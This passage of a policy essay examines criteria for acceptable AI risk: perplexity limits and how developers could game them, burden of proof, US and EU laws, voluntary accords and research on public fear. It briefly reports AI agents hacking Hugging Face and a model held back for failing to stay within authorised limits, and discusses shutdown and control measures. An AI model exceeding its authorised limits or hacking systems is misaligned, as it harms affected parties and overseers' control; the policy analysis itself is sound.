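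Test data are harder to standardise. The same model might have a loss of 0.15 units per byte on repetitive computer code and 0.25 on a novel, so a company that tested on code would look more advanced than one that tested on novels. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, but believes they could find ways to compare their models if they committed to transparency. OpenAI's own sample can't serve as the common test, because outsiders can't see its internal code. A public sample would soon end up in training data, and models could then score well by memorising it.

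An independent body could keep a secret test sample and run every company's pretrained models on it. Its choice of what to include would affect the results, because a model trained mostly on code would do better on code. The body would also need access to models before their developers finished them, which many outside testers don't get today.

Comparisons over time within OpenAI may have similar problems. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published values may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

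### Ability that the number misses

Pachocki himself points out that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the published curve as showing that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, although only GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model. A company could have stayed within a perplexity limit for most of that time while its models became far more capable.

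Benchmarks showed much of the progress that was not reflected in perplexity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines benchmark results into a single index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Pretraining began improving again in 2026 with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the drop in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Perplexity may therefore be a more informative measure of progress over the next few years than it was over the last few, but a limit on pretraining alone would still let companies add ability afterwards. Manheim and Stein-Perlman both think this makes such a limit inadequate. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover a second limit on finished models, but setting one would revive the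 disputes over tests that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous. Nor does a low perplexity score prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS, a business news site. A model trained on human writing should learn to predict both common mistakes and facts. Like other test scores, perplexity doesn't account for attackers or safeguards. Pachocki agrees that it doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but he values it because a drop may be a sign of abilities nobody has thought to test.

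Even the size of a drop in the score is hard to interpret. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can predict everything, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that allowed equal drops in the score could permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

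### Would companies cheat?

Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a perplexity limit would reward them for making their models look worse. Stein-Perlman thinks they could easily raise a model's perplexity while keeping almost all the abilities they care about. Suppose the limit bars models with an average log loss below 0.70, and a model has reached 0.69. If its developer raised the loss on one token in fifty by one unit, the average would rise by 0.02 to 0.71 and the model would pass. The developer could choose tokens that hardly matter, such as the dates at the top of files.

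Manheim concedes that a company could easily game the measure if it were willing to sabotage its own score on a known set of data. But he thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most other plausible measures. Testing on a secret sample would make cheating harder, as would checking whether a model's other abilities were suspiciously good for its perplexity.

Another of Stein-Perlman's objections applies to any limit on finished models. While a company waits at the limit, its researchers can keep discovering better training methods, so progress could jump when the limit rises or someone steals the methods. He would rather cap the compute developers may use, and his second choice is delays before deployment. A compute cap would slow the research as well as the final training run, although efficiency gains would weaken it over time.

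### Replies from other laboratories

The Vanguard USA notes that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes any other company agreeing to the idea. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that other laboratories' figures aren't available. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief has said that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. That is true of the raw numbers, but it could change if companies accepted a common test.

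Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of what models can do, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own perplexity scores even if nobody can compare them across companies yet, because the change between a company's successive models matters most at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hopes other companies will follow OpenAI, and calls perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

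That more modest use seems practical now. A company could agree to run a full set of danger tests whenever a new model's perplexity, measured on the same text and tokens each time, fell by a set amount below that of the last model it had tested. It wouldn't need its competitors' figures. It would also need a separate trigger for models that improved through later training, since their perplexity might not change.

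Dario Amodei's November proposal to let regulators block training resembles Pachocki's limits because it would apply when a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. A regulator could check the wait by comparing dates, and would need to measure the model's intelligence only to decide whether the rule applied.

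## How does disagreement over criteria affect debate and policy?

When people haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, the outcome of a dispute often depends on who has to prove their case. Some people want proof that an AI system is dangerous before a government restricts it, while others want proof that it is safe before a company may build or release it. Current tests can rarely prove either, so the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose.

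### Who has to prove what?

In Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that a company should have to show "someone who can say no" that it can keep an AI system under control before building it.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* supports this with an argument from corporate law. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if their company does far more damage. Society tolerates this limit for a chemical plant because insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims afterwards. Nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction, so the article concludes that governments must license and test advanced AI in advance. The argument is strong for extinction but much weaker for a hacked bank, which an insurer can compensate.

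President Donald Trump puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He told critics in September that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues in more detail that experts have reached no consensus on the risk of extinction. It adds that follow-up analyses traced the summer's hacking incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which companies can fix with known security practices.

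The lack of consensus is a good reply to anyone who claims extinction is likely, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptably low, which is what someone in Aguirre's position wants to know. The editorial supports outside audits and confidential disclosure of dangerous abilities, so it seems to require strong proof mainly for drastic measures.

An invented example shows what each rule costs. Suppose companies submit 100 models to a regulator, and four of them are dangerous.

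| Result of testing | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of safety | 36 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 60 | 3 |
| Clear evidence of danger | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that requires proof of danger stops only one of the four dangerous models. A regulator that requires proof of safety stops all four, but also holds back 60 safe ones. On expected harm alone, requiring proof of safety is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than 20 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. The damage could plausibly be that large if the model could help start a pandemic, but probably not if it only writes slightly better spam.

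The burden of proof matters only for the 63 inconclusive models, so better tests would make it matter less. With today's tests, the top row might be almost empty for the most capable models. If so, demanding proof of safety would amount to a ban, even if its supporters didn't intend one.

Two papers from 2025 deal with the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should guide policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about delay. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and warn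 that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether.

The papers differ in emphasis, but both favour rules that make companies produce evidence. In Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), Casper gave an example of the evidence that is missing. He said no AI company was publicly known to have done the equivalent of a fire drill, so we don't know whether the leading companies could completely shut down their models in an emergency. A compulsory drill would cost little, and people on both sides of the argument could learn from it.

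People also demand different amounts of proof for different harms. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes a split among supporters of regulation between those who fear uncontrollable AI and those who point to surveillance and poor working conditions for data labelers. The second group can already show that people have been harmed, and may see a long argument about extinction as a distraction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on the more urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one.

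Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* suggests a way to make the demand for proof more reasonable. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, want people to examine the steps that could lead to a catastrophe instead of trading probabilities of doom. They think this usually shows that new risks resemble old ones and need fairly ordinary precautions. That expectation is reasonable for hacking, where defenders know most of the steps, but less reassuring for dangers whose steps nobody has worked out.

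### California keeps a measure that its governor rejected

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They would also have had to be able to shut their models down and have an outsider audit them every year.

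Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill measured risk. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

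Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of risk. But the bill used size only to decide which developers had to take precautions, and developers could still have sold a large model that turned out to be harmless. Legislators could have answered his objection by adding a second test to cover small models with dangerous abilities.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature had kept the measure he objected to but weakened the obligations attached to it. SB 53 has no general duty to prevent critical harms and no compulsory audit. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A crude measure does less damage in a law like this, because a company wrongly included has to publish some documents but doesn't have to redesign its product. OpenAI, Google and Meta had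 all opposed SB 1047, so the choice of measure probably wasn't the only obstacle to that bill.

In The Progressive's opinion article *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a university student complains that companies have 15 days to report a catastrophe and that no public body can then act on it. Disclosure still helps, because journalists and competitors can compare the published frameworks and the state can fine a company that breaks its own promises. But the state can't object that a company has promised too little.

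### What do auditors check?

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Starting in 2028, according to Mother Jones, outside auditors will have to check whether developers comply with their own safety plans. This fills a gap, because a published plan does little if nobody checks whether the company follows it.

The lack of a shared criterion also limits what audits can show. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company being audited did not write. If an AI auditor's main reference is the developer's own plan, the result depends on what the developer chose to promise. Suppose one company plans to withhold any model with more than a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and another sets its limit at 1 in 100. Both could pass their audits, even if the second company's model were ten thousand times as risky. A developer might also fail because its plan was ambitious,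 while a less careful competitor passed.

California legislators have considered two other bills that rely on auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. The certifiers would have had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, which is the hardest question. If developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. The attorney general could refuse to approve lenient certifiers, but would need a standard for judging leniency.

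AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, including rules on independence. That would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor, but even an honest, independent auditor would still need a standard to audit against.

Two bills in Congress would let the federal government stop the use of a dangerous AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow or restrict their models, and would let senior officials order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would have outside experts check whether the leading companies follow their safety protocols and alert the secretary of commerce to catastrophic risks. The secretary could then stop people from using the model involved. Each bill has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. When Mother Jones reported on them in August, no committee had voted on either.

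An official who can shut down a model needs to know when to do it. If the law leaves "catastrophic risk" vague, a cautious official might act on a single alarming test while another waited for a disaster. The company could also challenge the shutdown in court, where the two sides' experts would disagree about how likely a catastrophe was.

In a policy framework published on 20 March 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws in favour of "light-touch" regulation, according to The Progressive. Companies have a fair complaint if every state defines danger differently, and common criteria would resolve it. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would also end the inconsistency, but it would remove the requirement to publish a safety plan, which is the duty these laws most clearly share.

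### Europe has penalties but no common limit

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum California penalty for one violation of SB 53.

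These are much stronger responses than any American state has. But under the Code of Practice that many developers use to show compliance, each company sets its own test of acceptable risk. If the Commission thought a developer's limit was far too high, it would have no European figure to compare that limit with. It would have to argue that the developer's reasoning was poor, and the developer could reply that its competitors use similar limits.

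The Commission might gradually create a common limit by accepting some companies' criteria and rejecting others. Courts and regulators have built up standards this way in other fields, but the process takes years, and in the meantime developers would have to guess which risks the Commission would tolerate.

European officials also need their own measurements to challenge a developer's. In July, France and Germany agreed that their AI evaluation bodies would work together and support the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) explains that the two governments want Europe to be able to evaluate models itself rather than leave the job to private laboratories or foreign authorities. Their declaration included no budget or specific projects. Without money for testing, the Commission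 would mostly be checking the companies' own reports.

### Promises in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, independent audits and more oversight by company boards. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Euronews reported it under the headline *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

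The companies also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", so they agreed on audits before they had agreed what the auditors would check. The Korea Times calls the accord a useful start, while Common Dreams equates this kind of self-regulation with no regulation. If the companies use those meetings to set a common limit and then publish it, outsiders will at least be able to notice when a company breaks it.

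French president Emmanuel Macron organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. SaferAI, which scored the companies' safety frameworks, also signed.

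ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to developing a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways to interrupt those models. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

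This is real progress on naming harms and on measuring them, but none of these commitments fixes how much risk is too much.

The call also has no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, agrees with its contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. He told Global News that voluntary standards haven't worked before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

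Several of the most important parties are missing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and neither have Google and Meta, although both companies signed the White House accord. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the list of participants included no official European Union representative. The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of any government in this debate, so its absence makes the common framework and European law less likely to use the same criteria.

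Still, the Paris Call is a clear advance on the last big AI meeting in Paris in February 2025. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, complained that that summit's final statement did almost nothing for safety. The United States refused to sign it, and Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Britain refused too, because the text wasn't clear enough about global governance. Olson wanted clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits, but there is still no international agreement on them.

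Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 2 December that the next six months would be essential for finding out whether the main AI powers can agree on safety measures. He was speaking after hackers stole information from Canadian government departments, apparently with the help of AI tools. He acknowledges in ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) that the American government takes a different position, although OpenAI and Anthropic support this kind of effort. Britain plans to make AI safety a priority when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

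### OpenAI withholds a model on its own tests

Companies have sometimes been stricter than any law required. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in the company's internal tests.

This is good evidence that a developer's own criteria can affect its decisions. OpenAI gave up a product launch while competitors were releasing new models, even though no regulator had ordered it to. A company that cared only about revenue could have called the failures rare and gone ahead.

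But OpenAI's decision doesn't bind other companies, which could get the same result and release their models anyway. "Reliably" could mean that the model overstepped once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand, and OpenAI could change its standard for the next model without outsiders noticing. A common criterion would state the test, the conditions and the highest failure rate allowed, so that the same result would lead to the same decision at every company.

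Without that information, people tend to argue about motives. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* accepts that AI executives have some legitimate concerns but also sees financial self-interest in their warnings. Companies about to sell shares benefit from products that sound all-powerful, it argues, and a slower pace suits them while they struggle to finance and build data centres. Common Dreams, by contrast, argues that financial commitments give companies a strong reason not to pause. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, or roughly $414 billion.

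Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows whether GPT-6.1 Astra was safe to release. A published failure rate and a limit agreed beforehand would have been more informative.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem of acting alone. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, but he now thought this wasn't enough. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes his warning that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly expressed support.

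Anthropic can invite evaluators in by itself, but coordinating a slowdown requires other companies. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Mother Jones, "It's very difficult to shut down progress unilaterally." Suppose two companies agree to halve their pace. If one measures pace by the computing power it uses and the other by its improvement on benchmarks, each could keep its promise while accusing the other of cheating. They would need a shared measure of progress and somebody to check it.

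### The case for speed

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal almost at once, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken literally, this would replace risk criteria with one person's judgement, and companies could not know in advance what he would allow.

His concern about China is more serious. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most advanced AI may come from developers whom the US government can't inspect or regulate. The world would then face much the same dangers somewhat later, and the United States would have less influence over them. Even without a rival, delay also harms patients who have to wait longer for medical discoveries that could help them.

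The night before Trump's post, Altman had written that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Aguirre argues that China doesn't benefit from an uncontrolled AI system either. He is probably right about a system that nobody can control, since it would threaten both countries. It is less clear that he is right about a system that is merely risky, because a government might accept a 1% chance of disaster to gain a military lead.

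The disagreement over speed therefore depends partly on whether other countries would accept the same limit and let someone check their compliance. A vague promise to be careful wouldn't reassure China or the United States. Each government would want to know which abilities the other had agreed not to build and what evidence would reveal a breach. Common criteria couldn't make either country accept a limit, but they would be needed to define one precisely enough to agree on.

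Governments can also want both speed and safety. Three weeks after the Paris meeting, Macron called for faster investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He could consistently argue that Europe should build more AI and test it properly. But an official deciding whether to delay a release for another month of testing needs to know which goal takes priority.

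### Does public fear change policy?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, try to explain why warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public pressure. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and the others work for a communications agency and a think tank. They aren't neutral about regulation, though many people in their movement don't welcome their conclusion.

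Their explanation depends on salience, or how highly people rank an issue among their concerns. Someone can be very worried about AI when asked and still vote on the cost of living. When an issue has low salience, officials and lobbyists influence the outcome more than the public does. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

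Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

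This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. All of them might persuade a lot of people, or even the top one might persuade very few. Respondents also didn't have to act on the messages. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the highest-scoring theme may not be the one that gets people to contact their representative.

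The test also predates the events of summer 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, extinction warnings reached far more people. Coxon's post had 153 million views within 36 hours. More than a million people have now signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which Aguirre helped to organise and which calls for AI to stay under meaningful human control. This response weakens the claim that the public won't engage with the subject, although signing a petition takes very little effort and it is unclear whether the interest will last.

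New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who considers public awareness "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk. It also observes that superintelligent AI had prompted little public protest, whereas fears of climate change and nuclear war had led to mass demonstrations.

The timing of the laws doesn't suggest that fear of extinction caused them. California passed SB 53 in 2025, when Seismic found that the public had little interest in the issue, and Illinois passed its audit law before Coxon resigned. Bullock thought the chances of a federal law had improved over the summer of 2026 because policymakers had learned how good Anthropic's Mythos models were at hacking. This demonstrated ability seems to have persuaded them more than general dread did. Public concern may still have helped by making it safer for politicians to support a law.

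The US congressional elections of November 2026 are a poor test of whether fear changes votes. Both main safety bills had sponsors from each party, so a voter who wanted such a law couldn't get it just by choosing one party over the other. Even where a supporter of regulation won, we would need to survey voters to learn which issues decided their choice. Political spending makes the results even harder to interpret, because groups have formed to help elect candidates who are inclined not to regulate AI.

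Data centres are a better example of public pressure producing a response. In September, Scripps News reported that the House of Representatives was voting on the costs of data centres while AI regulation stalled. In Canada, after well-publicised local opposition, the government reached an agreement with leading AI companies to limit noise and pollution from new centres. That agreement is also voluntary, but residents can hear the noise and officials can measure it, so it will be fairly easy to tell whether the companies have kept their word.

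## What drives public fear, and would agreed criteria reduce it?

People learn about most of AI's dangers from others, though they can judge some, such as a data centre's noise, for themselves. Since the disputes over nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers have studied how the public judges dangers it learns about from others. They found that fear depends only partly on how many deaths people expect, so a shared limit on expected deaths might do little to reduce it.

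### Imposed risks and dreaded ones

In a 1969 paper in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, rather than surveying people, and assumed that society had already settled on risks it found acceptable. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they don't. By that rule, someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death from skiing would accept only a 1-in-10-million chance from a power station that brought the same benefit.

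AI involves both risks that people choose and risks that others impose on them. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice accept the chance of a wrong answer, but nobody chooses to face a pandemic that a stranger started with AI's help.

Starr's assumption is weak because people often live with a risk they never accepted. Someone who smoked in 1940 hadn't weighed the chance of lung cancer, since few doctors knew that smoking caused it. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) mention the main alternative, surveying people about risk directly. Starr also counted only deaths, though he regarded this as the first phase of a fuller analysis.

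The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, reports that most of these ratings fall into two groups. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfairly shared. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show its effects.

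Dread was a better predictor than unfamiliarity of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity affects how people interpret an accident. A train crash that kills dozens of people may cause little alarm, because people know roughly how trains fail. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause much more alarm, because people take it as a sign that something worse may follow.

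Experts in these surveys mostly equated risk with yearly deaths. When several groups ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and the experts put it 20th. The League's members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than any of the other 29, but they thought a disastrous year could be far worse.

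### Where would AI fall?

AI seems to resemble nuclear power in both dread and unfamiliarity, but this is only an analogy. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) use rating scales from the same tradition to study AI, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) uses them to compare Germany with China. All three focus on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits, so they don't place AI on Slovic's two scales.

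*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that people tend to judge a technology safer if they find it useful, so some of the fear of AI may come from doubts about its usefulness. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers they surveyed with members of the British public in a 2023 survey. Both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. They differed much more on benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries.

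Polls give some indirect evidence on dread, since most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Unfamiliarity is harder to judge. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents but featuring a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in an answer, such as invented facts, but often missed problems that begin earlier, such as how developers collect data.

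A single position for "AI" would also hide large differences between uses. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Germans rated 71 AI tasks and saw deciding legal cases as a high risk with little benefit to society. A chatbot that half of American adults already use is probably fairly low on both of Slovic's scales, while an AI system that escapes human control is probably high on both. Researchers could check this by asking his original questions about each.

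### How a danger gets louder or quieter

People can fear a hazard one year and lose interest in it the next, even if the hazard hasn't changed. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this by comparing information about a danger to a signal passing through a stereo. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends each pick out part of the signal, strengthen or weaken it, and pass it on. People then react by protesting, buying less of a product or demanding new laws, and those reactions can do more damage than the original event.

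Repetition by different sources makes people more likely to believe a claim, and a prestigious source can make up for thin content, at least for a while. The 2023 statement on extinction contained no evidence but had hundreds of well-known signatories. Jacob Coxon's widely read post about his resignation from Anthropic gave a warning but no new test results. Kasperson and colleagues expected the public to discount press releases from the nuclear industry because the industry wanted to reassure people. Some of the loudest warnings about AI, however, come from the companies that build it, which may make those warnings more convincing.

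Society can also underreact to a danger. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Experts had documented these harms well, but the public showed little interest. Slow harms from AI may also get little attention, because they give journalists no single event to report.

Public fear can change what experts measure. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were then very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those. It knew that leaded petrol was also exposing many people to the chemical through the air, but the public heard mainly about food and water. People who write AI criteria could make the same mistake by starting with the dangers that dominate the news.

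Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public distorts it. Public alarm can correct an assessment that was too narrow, for example by drawing attention to lost confidence in institutions. That makes "amplification" an awkward word, since we can't tell whether alarm is excessive without some idea of how much is warranted, and nobody knows that for the worst AI risks.

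### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim at the University of Zurich in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity, another read about present harms, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within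 ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how people who had read about existential threats differed from the control group.

| Study, all in 2024 | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential harm | Impact of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | 0.28 points higher on a 5-point scale | Not measured |
| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Not measured in this form | 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a borderline result |
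| June | 4,800 in the US | 0.25 points higher on a 5-point scale | 0.11 points higher on a 10-point scale, consistent with no effect |

The warnings made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. People in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, but thought both would have about equally large impacts if they happened.

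The May result gives the critics some support. However, Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, about three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by chance even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the standard, and the larger June study didn't reproduce it. A strong distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

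The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, and months of alarming news might have a different effect. The experiments also can't show whether politicians or journalists neglect present harms when they focus on extinction, which is probably the more serious version of the critics' complaint. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present ones.

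Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction have limited effect because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives.

### Are people misjudging the odds?

One explanation for the gap between public and expert opinion is that people misjudge probabilities. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often 41 causes of death occurred. Participants thought murder was about as common as fatal strokes, although strokes killed roughly eleven times as many people. The news covers murders but rarely strokes, so murders come to mind more easily. If fear of AI works the same way, better information should reduce it.

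This explanation depends on having a true probability to compare people's beliefs with. Officials can work one out for strokes by counting cases, but they can't do this for AI catastrophes because none have happened. The public also doesn't always give higher estimates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought an AI disaster by 2050 was less likely than the experts did.

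Knowing more about AI also doesn't reliably make people calmer. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. Kieslich and colleagues cite another in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. Both results could be true, since the studies measured different things, but neither is evidence that a public information campaign would reduce fear by much.

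Another explanation is that people care about things a death count leaves out. Suppose two AI systems are each expected to kill ten people a year. One harms only adults who have read the warnings and chosen to use it, and the other harms people who have never heard of it. A regulator who counts only deaths would treat the two alike. Most people would probably object more to the second, and they wouldn't be making a mistake about probability.

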